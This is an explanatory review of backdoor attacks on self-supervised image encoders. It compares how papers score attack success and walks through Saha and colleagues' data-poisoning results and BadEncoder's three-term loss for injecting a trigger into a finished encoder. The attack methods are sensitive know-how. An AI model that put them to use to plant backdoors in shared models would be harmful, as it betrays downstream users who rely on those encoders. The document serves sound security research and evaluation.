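# Measuring backdoor success in self-supervised image encoders across downstream tasks

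## How an encoder without labels is attacked and scored

A self-supervised image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a feature vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents its content. Its developers train it on unlabelled images, often millions of them taken from the web. They or others then reuse it for classification problems that nobody had in mind during training, such as recognising traffic signs, house numbers or dog breeds. Each of these problems is called a downstream task and usually has its own fairly small labelled dataset.

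A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants in a model. The model behaves normally on ordinary images but gives the answer the attacker wants when an image carries the trigger, a pattern the attacker chose, such as a small coloured square in one corner. An ordinary classifier is easy to test by pasting the trigger on the test images and counting how many it assigns to the attacker's target class. An encoder outputs vectors rather than classes, so this test requires somebody to build a classifier on top of it. The score therefore depends on the downstream dataset, the target class and how the classifier is built, as well as on the encoder, and changing any one of these can change it a lot.

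### Learning from unlabelled pictures

Most of the encoders that researchers attack come from contrastive learning. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, described the method that serves as the usual example, SimCLR. It starts from a batch of $N$ images and makes two random variants of each one, by cropping out a random part and resizing it, distorting the colours and blurring. That gives $2N$ pictures. The encoder $f$ turns each picture into a feature vector $h$, and a small second network, the projection head, turns $h$ into a shorter vector $z$. Training then pushes the $z$ vectors of two variants of the same photo to point the same way, and away from everything else in the batch. For such a pair $(i,j)$ the loss is

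$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1,\,k\neq i}^{2N} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

The formula uses no labels. It amounts to a multiple-choice question in which the network must pick out the partner of picture $i$ from the other $2N-1$ pictures in the batch. The top of the fraction is the weight on the right answer, and the bottom is the total weight on all the options. If every option gets the same weight, the loss is $\log(2N-1)$. The loss falls towards zero as the right answer's share of the weight approaches one. The $2(N-1)$ wrong options are the negative examples, and SimCLR's default batch of 4,096 images provides 8,190 of them for every pair.

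The choice of random variants affects what a network learns. Chen and colleagues noticed that crops from one photo tend to share a colour distribution, so a network can solve the training task by comparing colours and learn little else. Adding colour distortion removed that shortcut. A network may learn any easily detected feature that two variants of a picture share, and attackers who poison the training images depend on this.

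Plenty of negatives means either a huge batch or a trick. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, had supplied the trick a few months earlier, in a method known as MoCo. One encoder turns the first variant of an image into a query $q$. A second encoder turns the other variant into the matching key $k_+$. The negatives come from a queue of keys left over from recent batches: each new batch joins the queue and the oldest one leaves. The loss has the same shape as SimCLR's. With the logarithm of the fraction split into two terms, it reads

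$$\log\Big(e^{\,q\cdot k_+/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\,q\cdot n_j/\tau}\Big) - \frac{q\cdot k_+}{\tau}$$

where $n_1, \dots, n_K$ are the negative keys in the queue, and $K$ no longer depends on the batch size. The difficulty is that the queue holds keys from slightly different versions of the key encoder, and if that encoder changes fast the old keys stop being comparable with the new. MoCo therefore trains only the query encoder by gradient descent. The key encoder's weights trail behind it by the rule $\theta_k \leftarrow m\theta_k + (1-m)\theta_q$ with $m = 0.999$. In the experiments of He and colleagues a value of 0.9 worked much worse, and simply copying the query encoder across gave poor results.

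BYOL and SimSiam, later methods that appear in the attack literature, do not use this loss but still train the network to give similar features to two variants of one image.

After SimCLR's training ends, its user discards the projection head and keeps only $f$. The loss is computed on $z$, but linear classifiers do more than ten percentage points better on $h$. Chen and colleagues conjecture that training removes information from $z$ about whatever the random variants change, such as colour or orientation, and that the head allows $h$ to keep it. To test this, they trained small networks to identify which of four rotations an image had undergone. The networks were correct 67.6% of the time from $h$ and 25.6% from $z$, where guessing gives 25%. A backdoor therefore has to affect $h$, because one confined to the projection head would be discarded with it.

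### Ways of attaching labels

What the downstream user receives is a finished encoder $f$. On top of it the user puts a classifier $g$, so that the prediction for an image $x$ is $g(f(x))$. (In the SimCLR paper the letter $g$ stands for the projection head; here it always means the downstream classifier.)

The most common choice is a linear probe, in which the encoder stays frozen and $g$ is a single linear layer. It scores each class $k$ by $w_k \cdot f(x) + b_k$ and picks the highest. The SimCLR and MoCo experiments both use it to measure feature quality. An MLP probe also leaves the encoder frozen but has hidden layers, so it can draw curved boundaries between classes. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021), the first attack on a finished encoder, used an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 neurons. A nearest-neighbour classifier needs no training. It stores the feature vectors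 of some labelled images and gives a new image the most common label among the stored vectors closest to its own.

Zero-shot classification needs no labelled images but does need a text encoder, so it works only with models such as CLIP that learned from image-caption pairs. The user writes a sentence for each class ("a photo of a stop sign"), embeds the sentences, and assigns an image to the class whose sentence embedding is most similar to the image's embedding.

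Unlike a linear probe, fine-tuning uses the labelled data to change the encoder's weights as well, which can raise accuracy considerably. With SimCLR's biggest network, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues got 60.0% from a linear probe and 92.1% from fine-tuning on a dataset of car models. On the ten everyday classes of CIFAR-10, they got 95.3% and 98.6%. A backdoor that survives a linear probe may not survive fine-tuning, so a success rate measured with one method is, by itself, weak evidence of the rate with the other.

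### What the attacker controls

There are two standard assumptions about the attacker, and the literature on both goes back to 2021.

In data poisoning the attacker only supplies pictures. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who puts doctored images on public websites and waits for a data-collection script to scrape them. This attacker doesn't control training or need to know the network's architecture, optimiser or hyperparameters, but does need pictures of the target class, and pastes the trigger on some of them. Saha and colleagues believe the attack works because the trigger is a rigid pattern that hardly varies between two variants of an image. In their account, the network can easily detect the trigger, and because it only ever appears beside, say, a Rottweiler, its features end up close to those of Rottweilers. In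 their main experiments about 650 images carried the trigger, 0.5% of the training set. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, also poison at most 0.5% of the training set and likewise assume that the attacker knows neither the network nor the learning method.

A poisoning attacker does not control the victim's training code, which may affect the attack's success rate. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) reports a re-run of CTRL, a poisoning attack introduced in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022). The re-run's success rate differed from the original, and the 2024 paper attributes this to the victim's training code. The newer code produced an encoder with almost 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.2% for the original code.

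In encoder injection, the attacker has the encoder's weights. Jia and colleagues describe two such attackers. One is a dishonest provider who trains the encoder and distributes it, and the other is a third party who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it, for instance on GitHub. Both also have unlabelled images and at least one reference input, which is an image of the target class. The attacker retrains the encoder so that triggered images land near the reference input in feature space while clean images stay roughly where they were.

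*DEFUSE* (2026), a paper on defences, uses a wider version called training manipulation, in which the attacker controls the data, the architecture and the whole training pipeline. Attackers' knowledge of the downstream task also varies. In *BadEncoder* the attacker picks the task and the target class in advance, whereas *DSBA* (2026), a newer injection attack, assumes the attacker does not know the downstream tasks. Both papers state that the attack only reaches people who take their encoder from an untrusted source. A poisoning attacker can also reach a developer who trains everything in-house, if the developer scrapes training data from the web.

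Neither attacker touches the downstream labels or the training of the classifier. For a linear probe it is easy to write down what this means. With $x \oplus e$ for an image $x$ that carries the trigger $e$, the probe assigns that image to the target class $t$ only if

$$(w_t - w_k)\cdot f(x \oplus e) + (b_t - b_k) > 0 \quad \text{for every other class } k.$$

The attacker influences the encoder $f$, but the weights $w$ and $b$ are learned from someone else's labelled data, which the attacker never sees. An attack can therefore gather all triggered images into a tight cluster and still fail because the cluster lies on the wrong side of a boundary. An attack using the same encoder can also succeed on one dataset and fail on another where the neighbouring classes are different.

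Sometimes the downstream dataset doesn't include the target class. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, a 2025 paper on removing backdoors, tests a CLIP encoder whose backdoor targets "truck" on several downstream datasets, two of which, Food101 and VOC2007, have no truck class. For the linear probes, the experimenters added truck images from another dataset to the training sets. This is a reasonable fix, and the attack remained effective, but the resulting score measures how well the attack would work if the downstream task included the target class.

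### The scores

Let the downstream test set hold $n$ images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$. Write $f_0$ for the clean encoder and $g_0$ for the classifier built on it, $f_1$ for the backdoored encoder and $g_1$ for the classifier built on that. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy (clean encoder)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[\,g_0(f_0(x_i)) = y_i\,]$$

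$$\text{clean accuracy (backdoored encoder)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[\,g_1(f_1(x_i)) = y_i\,]$$

$$\text{attack success rate (ASR)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[\,g_1(f_1(x_i \oplus e)) = t\,]$$

$$\text{baseline ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[\,g_0(f_0(x_i \oplus e)) = t\,]$$

$$\text{triggered accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[\,g_1(f_1(x_i \oplus e)) = y_i\,]$$

An attacker wants the two clean accuracies to be nearly equal, since a drop might lead the user to discard the encoder. The baseline ASR measures how often the trigger would produce the target class without a backdoor, and it can be high. Jia and colleagues report 10.38% for STL-10, a set of ten everyday object classes, and 37.53% for SVHN, an unbalanced set of house-number digits in which their target, the digit one, is the most frequent class. Triggered accuracy, which *BackdoorBench* (2024), a general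 benchmark for backdoor attacks, calls "robust accuracy", helps separate two kinds of failure that the ASR cannot distinguish. A triggered image that misses the target class may still get its correct label, or it may get some other wrong label.

The formulas above count every test image, including those that already belong to the target class. *BITE* (2022), on backdoors in text classifiers, computes the ASR only over test items from other classes. This seems closer to the meaning of "success", because if the target class is "truck", a truck given that label is hardly evidence that the attack worked.

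Suppose a downstream test set has 1,000 images in ten equal classes, one of which is the target. With the trigger added, the classifier on the clean encoder assigns 90 of the 100 target-class images and 45 of the 900 others to the target class. The classifier on the backdoored encoder assigns 95 of the target-class images and 720 of the others to it.

| | Counting all 1,000 images | Counting the 900 non-target images |
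|---|---|---|
| Baseline ASR | (90 + 45) / 1,000 = 13.5% | 45 / 900 = 5% |
| ASR | (95 + 720) / 1,000 = 81.5% | 720 / 900 = 80% |
| Difference | 68 points | 75 points |

The ASR itself barely moves between the two columns. The baseline falls by nearly two thirds, and the apparent effect of the backdoor grows by seven points, though nothing about the encoder has changed. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of test images in the target class, $\rho$ the share of those that stay there under the trigger, and $a$ the success rate on all the other images, then

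$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = \pi\rho + (1-\pi)\,a.$$

So the choice matters most when $a$ is small and $\pi$ is large. With a hundred balanced classes, it shifts the result by at most one percentage point. With ten, an attack that has no effect can still show an ASR of up to about 10%, and a reported 12% may not indicate a working attack.

*BadEncoder* computes ASR over the whole test set with the trigger added, including target-class images, so one would expect a baseline of about 10% on ten-class STL-10. Chen, Gui and colleagues do not state their denominator, but their clean-encoder figures suggest that they also include target-class images. With BYOL on CIFAR-10, the clean encoder has 88.3% accuracy and an ASR of 8.0%. If the 11.7% of errors are spread evenly over the classes, only about 1.3% of non-target images would be assigned to any given wrong class. Most of the 8.0% must then be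 correctly classified target-class images, unless the trigger itself shifts many clean-encoder predictions to the target class, which seems unlikely.

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026), on neuro-symbolic models, uses a third convention, counting only the samples that the backdoored model classified correctly before the trigger was added. This excludes errors unrelated to the backdoor, but it also makes the denominator depend on the model under test, so two encoders with different clean accuracy are scored on different sets of images.

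### Two meanings of "BA"

The abbreviations are easier to misread than the denominators. Jia and colleagues use CA for the clean downstream classifier's accuracy on clean images, and BA, "backdoored accuracy", for the backdoored classifier's accuracy on the same images. The attacker wants a high BA. *CorruptEncoder* (2022), a poisoning attack, defines both terms the same way.

In the main results table of Chen, Gui and colleagues, the numbers show fairly clearly that BA is accuracy on triggered images, though the text expands it only as "backdoored accuracy". For their strongest poisoning variant, with a MoCo v2 encoder on ImageNet-100 (a hundred classes from the ImageNet photo collection), the table gives a CA of 68.1%, a BA of 2.4% and an ASR of 97.3%. If BA were accuracy on clean images, that encoder would be useless, but the text describes all the attacks as keeping the encoder's utility.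 For CTRL, which fails in the same setting, the figures are 67.6%, 67.6% and 1.1%. BA therefore stays high when the attack fails and collapses when it works, as accuracy on triggered images would.

The CIFAR-10 results provide a further check. If an attack sends nearly every triggered image in a balanced ten-class test to the target class, accuracy on triggered images (BA) should be about 10%, because the tenth of the images that belong to that class still count as correct. One attack reaches an ASR of at least 98.7% with all four learning methods, and its BA is between 10.1% and 11.0%, as expected.

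The meaning of CA also seems to have changed. In *BadEncoder* (2021), CA is measured with the clean encoder, so each downstream dataset has one value regardless of the attack. In the 2025 table, CA varies by attack (from 66.5% to 82.8% on CIFAR-10 with MoCo v2), which suggests that it was measured with the attacked encoder. If so, it corresponds to what *BadEncoder* calls BA.

| Quantity | Jia and colleagues | *CorruptEncoder* | Chen, Gui and colleagues, main table |
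|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, clean encoder | CA | CA | absent (given separately as ACC) |
| Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder | BA | BA | CA, apparently |
| Triggered accuracy, backdoored encoder | not a metric | not a metric | BA, apparently |
| Baseline ASR | ASR-B | ASR under "No Attack" | absent (given separately as ASR) |

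## Saha and colleagues (2021): poisoned images scored by false positives

Saha and colleagues believed they were the first to study backdoors in self-supervised encoders, and their results show how much a score can vary. They reported success as a count of false positives, meaning images of other classes that the downstream classifier assigns to the target class, rather than as a percentage. Their counts cover ten target classes, several pre-training methods and two sizes of labelled dataset. Converted to an ASR, the counts for the three methods that the attack affects range from 0.3% to 86%.

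### The set-up

Saha and colleagues pre-trained on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of about 1,300 images each. For each run they picked a target class, took half of its images (about 650, or 0.5% of the dataset) and pasted a trigger at a random position on each. The trigger was a 50×50-pixel square, made by enlarging a 4×4 grid of random colours so that the blocks blur into each other. They took ten such squares from an earlier paper and paired each with a different target class.

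They then trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on the poisoned data with each of five methods. Besides MoCo v2 and BYOL they used MSF, short for mean shift, which matches two variants of an image as those two do and also pulls the image towards the nearest neighbours of its variant. The other two methods are older. Jigsaw trains a network to work out the order of shuffled tiles, and RotNet trains it to recognise by what angle someone has turned the picture. Neither compares two variants of an image, so if the attack depends on that comparison it should fail on both. (The experimenters also attacked a masked autoencoder, but fine-tuned it instead of using a linear probe.)

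Saha and colleagues trained a linear probe on each frozen encoder, using either 1% (about 13 per class) or 10% of the labelled images. None of these images contained the trigger. They tested the probe on the ordinary validation set, then on the same set with the trigger added to every image. They repeated the whole procedure with a clean encoder.

### From counts to a success rate

Saha and colleagues describe the attacker's aim as producing false positives for the target class, so counting them measures the attack's success directly. The count excludes images that belong to the target class, as the stricter ASR convention does. Like an ASR, it needs a clean-encoder baseline.

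In an earlier draft, Saha and colleagues also divided the target's false positives by the highest count for any class. A value of 1 means that the trigger sends more images to the target than to any other class. In one set of MoCo v2 runs with ambulance as the target, the ratio was 0.60. Ambulance received 77 images, so some other class must have received about 128. An ASR doesn't show whether another class received more images than the target, and the later version of the paper omits the ratio.

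The denominator comes from Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original. The validation set has 5,000 images, 50 for each class, so at most 99 × 50 = 4,950 can be false positives for a given target:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{false positives}}{4{,}950} \times 100\%$$

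These are averages over the ten pairs, with the probe trained on 1% of the labels. Accuracies are percentages, with the clean encoder's first and the backdoored encoder's second.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered images | False positives, backdoored | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 49.9 → 50.1 | 47.0 → 42.5 | 461 | 9.3% |
| BYOL | 60.0 → 61.6 | 53.2 → 38.9 | 1,442 | 29.1% |
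| MSF | 59.0 → 60.1 | 54.6 → 39.6 | 830 | 16.8% |
| Jigsaw | 19.2 → 20.2 | 17.0 → 17.8 | 58 | 1.2% |
| RotNet | 20.3 → 20.3 | 17.4 → 13.7 | 63 | 1.3% |

The poison did not reduce clean accuracy here. With 10% of the labels, the two encoders also stay within a point of each other, at 62.2% and 61.6% for MoCo v2 and 72.9% and 72.7% for BYOL. The baseline is also low, as no clean encoder classified more than 126 triggered images as the target class, an ASR of 2.5%. The printed averages for the clean MoCo v2 and BYOL encoders are 23 and 15 images, while the rows above them imply averages closer to 30 for both, but all of these are below 1%.

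The MoCo v2 attack adds roughly 430 images to the target class, while accuracy on triggered images falls by 4.5 points, or about 225 images. The probe would therefore probably have misclassified around half of the added images even without the trigger. With classifiers this weak, an ASR of 9% overstates the share of answers that the trigger makes wrong.

Judged by false positives, Jigsaw and RotNet behave as predicted. Both produce close to the 49.5 per class expected from random guessing. Their accuracy of about 20% makes this comparison less convincing, since an encoder that hardly recognises a Rottweiler cannot strongly associate the trigger with one. But with 10% of the labels, their accuracy rises to 35% and 41%, and the counts are still only 46 and 32. The trigger does affect RotNet, since its accuracy on triggered images is 3.7 points lower than the clean encoder's, and 8 points lower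 with more labels, but the errors don't concentrate in the target class.

### Ten classes, ten triggers

The averages don't show most of the variation, so here are the false positives for every pair, with the probe trained on 1% and then on 10% of the labels.

| Target class | MoCo v2, 1% | MoCo v2, 10% | BYOL, 1% | BYOL, 10% | MSF, 1% | MSF, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rottweiler | 458 | 1,310 | 966 | 1,977 | 14 | 382 |
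| Tabby cat | 1,480 | 1,369 | 1,869 | 2,514 | 35 | 156 |
| Ambulance | 103 | 72 | 916 | 429 | 2,520 | 2,908 |
| Pickup truck | 96 | 158 | 378 | 564 | 334 | 482 |
| Laptop | 525 | 735 | 1,823 | 3,522 | 1,321 | 2,065 |
| Goose | 352 | 544 | 2,635 | 2,408 | 607 | 3,379 |
| Pirate ship | 466 | 591 | 1,045 | 1,138 | 1,435 | 996 |
| Gas mask | 235 | 257 | 3,682 | 4,274 | 1,309 | 1,262 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 243 | 218 | 289 | 682 | 624 | 2,365 |
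| American lobster | 653 | 805 | 820 | 1,214 | 103 | 919 |
| Average | 461 | 606 | 1,442 | 1,872 | 830 | 1,491 |
| Average ASR | 9.3% | 12.2% | 29.1% | 37.8% | 16.8% | 30.1% |

With 1% of the labels, the attack on MoCo v2 has an ASR of 1.9% when the target is a pickup truck and 29.9% when it is a tabby cat. Testing only the pickup truck would suggest that MoCo v2 is nearly immune. For BYOL, the ASR ranges from 5.8% (vacuum cleaner) to 74.4% (gas mask). Which targets are easy also depends on the method. Ambulance is one of the two hardest targets for MoCo v2 and the easiest for MSF.

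Several things could cause this. Some classes may form a tight group in feature space that is easy to attach a trigger to, and some colour squares may be easier to detect or survive colour distortion better. Chance also plays a part, through the network's starting weights, the choice of images to poison and the few labelled images given to the probe. Since each class is always paired with the same trigger, the table doesn't show whether tabby cats are an easy target or trigger number 11 is an easy trigger. Testing every class with every trigger would take a hundred training runs per method instead of ten, and Saha and colleagues mention the cost of computing as a constraint.

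In another experiment, Saha and colleagues pasted a trigger on a random 5% of all the training images, rather than on images of one class, and tested five of the ten triggers this way on MoCo v2. Trigger 10 lowered accuracy on triggered images from 46.5% to 30.6%, while trigger 12 had no effect. In the targeted attack, trigger 10 was paired with the Rottweiler and trigger 12 with the ambulance, and the ambulance pair was one of MoCo v2's two weakest. So part of the difference between those targets probably comes from the trigger and not from the class. But trigger 12 worked very well on MSF, so a trigger that is weak for one learning method can be strong for another.

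Tejankar and colleagues trained new encoders on the same ten pairs, again with 1% of the labels, and averaged each score over five evaluation runs. Their averages were higher, at 703 false positives for MoCo v2 (14.2%) and 2,080 for BYOL (42.0%). The order of the targets was mostly the same for MoCo v2, with tabby cat and lobster still the two easiest and ambulance and pickup truck the two hardest. The rank correlation between the two studies' counts is 0.83 for MoCo v2, where 1 would mean an identical order, but only 0.27 for BYOL. With BYOL, the vacuum cleaner went from 289 false positives to 3,210, and the laptop from 1,823 to 356. These differences don't measure chance alone, because the studies may have used different linear-probe procedures and the clean BYOL encoder's accuracy was 65.7% instead of 60.0%. It still seems unwise to call any class an easy or hard BYOL target based on one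 run.

The number of false positives also depends on when training stops. Tejankar and colleagues scored one BYOL encoder, with Rottweiler as the target, every 20 epochs (passes through the training data) of a single run. The trigger produced 3,145 false positives at epoch 60, 1,787 at epoch 80, 2,690 at epoch 100, 1,420 at epoch 160 and 1,927 at epoch 200, when training ended. ASR therefore ranged from 29% to 64%, while clean accuracy rose steadily from 53% to 66%.

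### More labels for the probe

The two columns for each method in the table above use the same encoders, so the triggered images have the same feature vectors in both and only the probe's weights differ. Using ten times as many labels raises the average ASR by about 30% in relative terms for MoCo v2 and BYOL, and by 80% for MSF.

A plausible reason is that 13 images are too few to show where a class lies in feature space, so the probe's boundary may cut off some of the triggered images. More labels would give a better estimate of the target region, which would then include more of those images. A user who collects more labels to improve the classifier therefore also makes the backdoor more effective. The extreme case is MSF with goose as its target, where false positives rise from 607 to 3,379.

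However, 7 of the 30 counts fall when the number of labels increases. The counts are whole numbers, which suggests that each comes from a single probe. If so, the size of the labelled set changes together with the images drawn for it, and a fall such as BYOL's on ambulance, from 916 to 429, may reflect an unusual draw of 13 ambulances more than the number of labels. Training several probes per encoder, each on a different draw, would separate the effect of the draw from that of the number of labels.

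The earlier draft also reports results with all the labels, for MoCo v2 on five of the ten pairs. With half the target images poisoned, those pairs averaged 571 false positives. In the later paper, the same pairs averaged 359 with 1% of the labels and 585 with 10%. The two versions may not have used the same encoders, but if their results are comparable, false positives increase between 1% and 10% of the labels and then level off.

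### Triggered images that land on the wrong dog

MSF has the two strangest results in the table. With the Rottweiler as target and 1% of the labels, the backdoored encoder produces 14 false positives and the clean one 15, so by ASR the attack did nothing. Yet accuracy on triggered images is 38.8% with the backdoored encoder and 53.9% with the clean one, a difference of about 750 correct answers. The tabby cat shows the same pattern. Saha and colleagues don't report which classes the misclassified images were assigned to.

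Saha and colleagues ran the attack on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They poisoned every Rottweiler image, 0.1% of the 1.3 million images, then trained MoCo v2 and fitted a probe on 1% of the labels. Clean accuracy was 29.7%, against 30.0% for the clean encoder. False positives for Rottweiler rose from 52 to 1,013. Since 49,950 of the 50,000 validation images belong to other classes, the strict ASR is 2.0%.

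The five classes with the most false positives were all dog breeds: Doberman, Staffordshire bullterrier, schipperke, EntleBucher and Rottweiler. If the paper lists them in order, each of the other four drew at least as many images as Rottweiler, which drew 1,013. The five classes together would then have drawn more than 5,000 images, about a tenth of the validation set and five times the number counted in the strict ASR. The encoder seems to have learned to associate the trigger with something like "stocky dark dog", and the probe that assigned the breed was trained on only 13 examples of each.

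In a second run, the experimenters poisoned a tenth of the images in each of ten cat classes, from Persian cat to jaguar, again 0.1% of the data in total. Five of the ten classes with the most false positives were cats, led by Egyptian cat (1,538), tabby cat (608) and tiger cat (561).

Whether this counts as success depends on the downstream task. If the classes are "dog", "cat" and "car", every triggered image classified as some breed of dog would count as a success, but most would not if the task separates breeds. One could instead measure the share of triggered non-dog images that the probe classifies as any breed of dog, with the clean encoder's share as the baseline. Saha and colleagues report only the leading classes, so the exact share is unknown.

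A later paper, *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, reports a success rate of 2% or less for an earlier poisoning attack on ImageNet-100. If that attack is this one, as seems likely, the figure doesn't fit the 9% to 29% obtained by converting the ImageNet-100 counts, but it does match the thousand-class run.

### How much poison

Saha and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate, training MoCo v2 with the trigger on between 0.05% and 1% of ImageNet-100. At 1%, false positives averaged 1,683, an ASR of 34.0%. At 0.5%, the average was 461, as reported above. At 0.05%, about 65 images, the backdoored encoder hardly differed from the clean one.

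Doubling the poison rate from 0.5% to 1% therefore multiplies the false positives by 3.7. The earlier draft has a similar jump on its five pairs, from 571 to 2,383. The larger number of poisoned images may not be the only cause. At 1%, every image of the target class carries the trigger, so the encoder never sees a clean one, while at 0.5% half of them are clean. In these runs, the number of poisoned images always changes together with the share of the class they make up.

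Percentages are also hard to compare across datasets. A rate of 0.1% is about 130 images on ImageNet-100 and 1,300 on the full ImageNet. Saha and colleagues suggest that a few hundred poisoned images might be enough in a much larger dataset, but they did not test this.

### One view or both

In the earlier draft, Saha and colleagues attributed the encoder's association between the trigger and the target class to random cropping. A crop may include the trigger in one variant of a dog photo and miss it in the other, and training the encoder to represent the two variants similarly would then teach it that the trigger and the dog are alike. For the later version, they tested this explanation on MoCo v2 by giving one encoder branch a variant of each poisoned image with the trigger and the other branch a variant without it.

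The attack had almost no effect. Average false positives fell from 461 to 52, and accuracy on triggered images was 47.2%, within half a point of a clean encoder's. This rules out cropping as the main cause, and Saha and colleagues replaced that explanation with the rigid-pattern one.

Saha and colleagues also added triggers in both views to another 0.5% of images from random classes, to teach the network what the trigger looks like. That gave 47 false positives. This second test is harder to interpret because the trigger no longer appears only in the target class, which the attack requires under either explanation. The first test is fairly clear, but it shows only that the trigger must sometimes be in both views. In a normal poisoned run, random cropping produces pairs with the trigger in both views, one or neither, and the pairs with it in only one view could still help once the network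 has learned to detect it.

### A downstream task the encoder had not seen

In all the runs by Saha and colleagues, the downstream task has the same classes as the pre-training data, which is the easiest case for the attacker. Tejankar and colleagues tested a different downstream task, Food101, a dataset of 101 kinds of dish. They put the trigger on all 700 training images of one Food101 class, added these to ImageNet-100 and trained BYOL on the mixture. The linear probe then had to classify Food101 images, where 5,000 of the 5,050 validation images belong to other classes.

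Across four target dishes, the backdoored encoder averaged 3,127 false positives (an ASR of 62.5%), compared with 28 (0.6%) for the clean encoder. ASR again varied widely, from 43% for panna cotta to 86% for deviled eggs. The average is higher than the 42.0% that the same team measured for BYOL on ImageNet-100, but the two are not directly comparable. In the Food101 runs, every pre-training image of the target dish carried the trigger, and the probe had all the labels instead of 1% of them. The ImageNet-100 results suggest that both differences raise ASR.

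## BadEncoder (2021): a backdoor written into a finished encoder

The attacker in Saha and colleagues' work could only add poisoned images to an encoder's training data. In BadEncoder, which Jia and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022, the attacker has the encoder's weights and keeps training it until images with the trigger have nearly the same features as a chosen photograph, called the reference input. The attack succeeded 95% to 99.7% of the time in their main experiment, but the rate depends heavily on the reference input. With an unsuitable one, it was 0.23%.

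### The three loss terms

The attacker begins with a clean encoder $f_0$ and trains a copy of it, $f_1$. Besides the trigger $e$, this takes a reference input $r$ (say, a photo of a truck from the web) and a set $S$ of unlabelled pictures, which Jia and colleagues call the shadow dataset. The training minimises the sum of three terms, here named the pull, the anchor and the utility term. With one reference input they are

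$$L_{\text{pull}} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \mathrm{sim}\big(f_1(x \oplus e),\, f_1(r)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = -\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f_1(r),\, f_0(r)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{utility}} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \mathrm{sim}\big(f_1(x),\, f_0(x)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, as in SimCLR's loss, so each term is at best −1.

The pull term gives triggered images, whatever they show, nearly the same features as the reference input. The anchor term keeps the reference input's features close to those the clean encoder gave it. Without it, the features of the reference input and the triggered images could converge anywhere, including in a region that a downstream classifier labels "ship". The utility term keeps the features of ordinary images close to their old values, so that classifiers built on the encoder stay accurate.

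None of the formulas contains a downstream label or classifier, so the training determines which features the encoder produces for triggered images, but not which label a downstream classifier assigns to those features.

### Taking the terms away

Jia and colleagues left out one term at a time and measured the result on STL-10 with "truck" as the target class. The clean encoder's accuracy there is 76.14%, and the baseline ASR is 10.38%.

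| Terms used | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| No pull | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| No anchor | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| No utility | 50.08% | 9.09% |

Without the pull there is no backdoor, and the ASR is about what the clean encoder gives.

Removing the anchor lowers ASR by 40 points, to 59%, but leaves clean accuracy unchanged. The partial success is odd because BadEncoder gathers all triggered images in one place in feature space, so a downstream classifier should give them all the same label. The cluster had probably drifted onto the boundary between trucks and a neighbouring class, so the classifier split it between the two labels.

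The utility term is meant to protect clean accuracy, which falls by 26 points without it. An encoder that returned the vector $f_0(r)$ for every picture would be useless for classification, but it would bring both the pull and the anchor to −1, their best possible value. Only the utility term rules this out, and training without it seems to have produced a partial version of this failure. The ASR also drops sharply because, as Jia and colleagues explain, the weakened classifier mislabels the reference input itself.

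9.48% and 9.09% look like the same failure but probably have different causes. In the run without the pull, most triggered images presumably keep their correct labels. In the run without the utility term, they may well all go to one wrong class. Accuracy on triggered images would distinguish the two cases, but Jia and colleagues did not measure it.

BadEncoder also varied the weights on the loss terms, which are all 1 by default. The ASR held steady with the anchor term's weight as high as 10 but began to fall once the utility term's weight passed about 1.

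### Results on four datasets

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, STL-10, SVHN and GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs in 43 categories, with all images at 32×32 pixels. Jia and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR for 1,000 epochs on either CIFAR-10 or STL-10. They attacked this encoder once for each of the other three datasets and then trained MLP probes on its features. The trigger was a white 10×10 square in the bottom right corner, covering about a tenth of the image. The shadow dataset was 50,000 images from the pre-training set.

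Each dataset had one target class (priority sign, digit one, truck or airplane) and one reference input from the web. The accuracy column lists the clean encoder's result first and the backdoored encoder's second.

| Pre-training data | Downstream task | Clean accuracy | Baseline ASR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 81.84% → 82.27% | 2.79% | 98.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 58.50% → 69.32% | 37.53% | 99.14% |
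| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 76.14% → 76.18% | 10.38% | 99.73% |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | 76.12% → 76.63% | 1.67% | 95.04% |
| STL-10 | SVHN | 55.35% → 65.59% | 46.11% | 97.64% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 86.77% → 86.55% | 12.30% | 98.51% |

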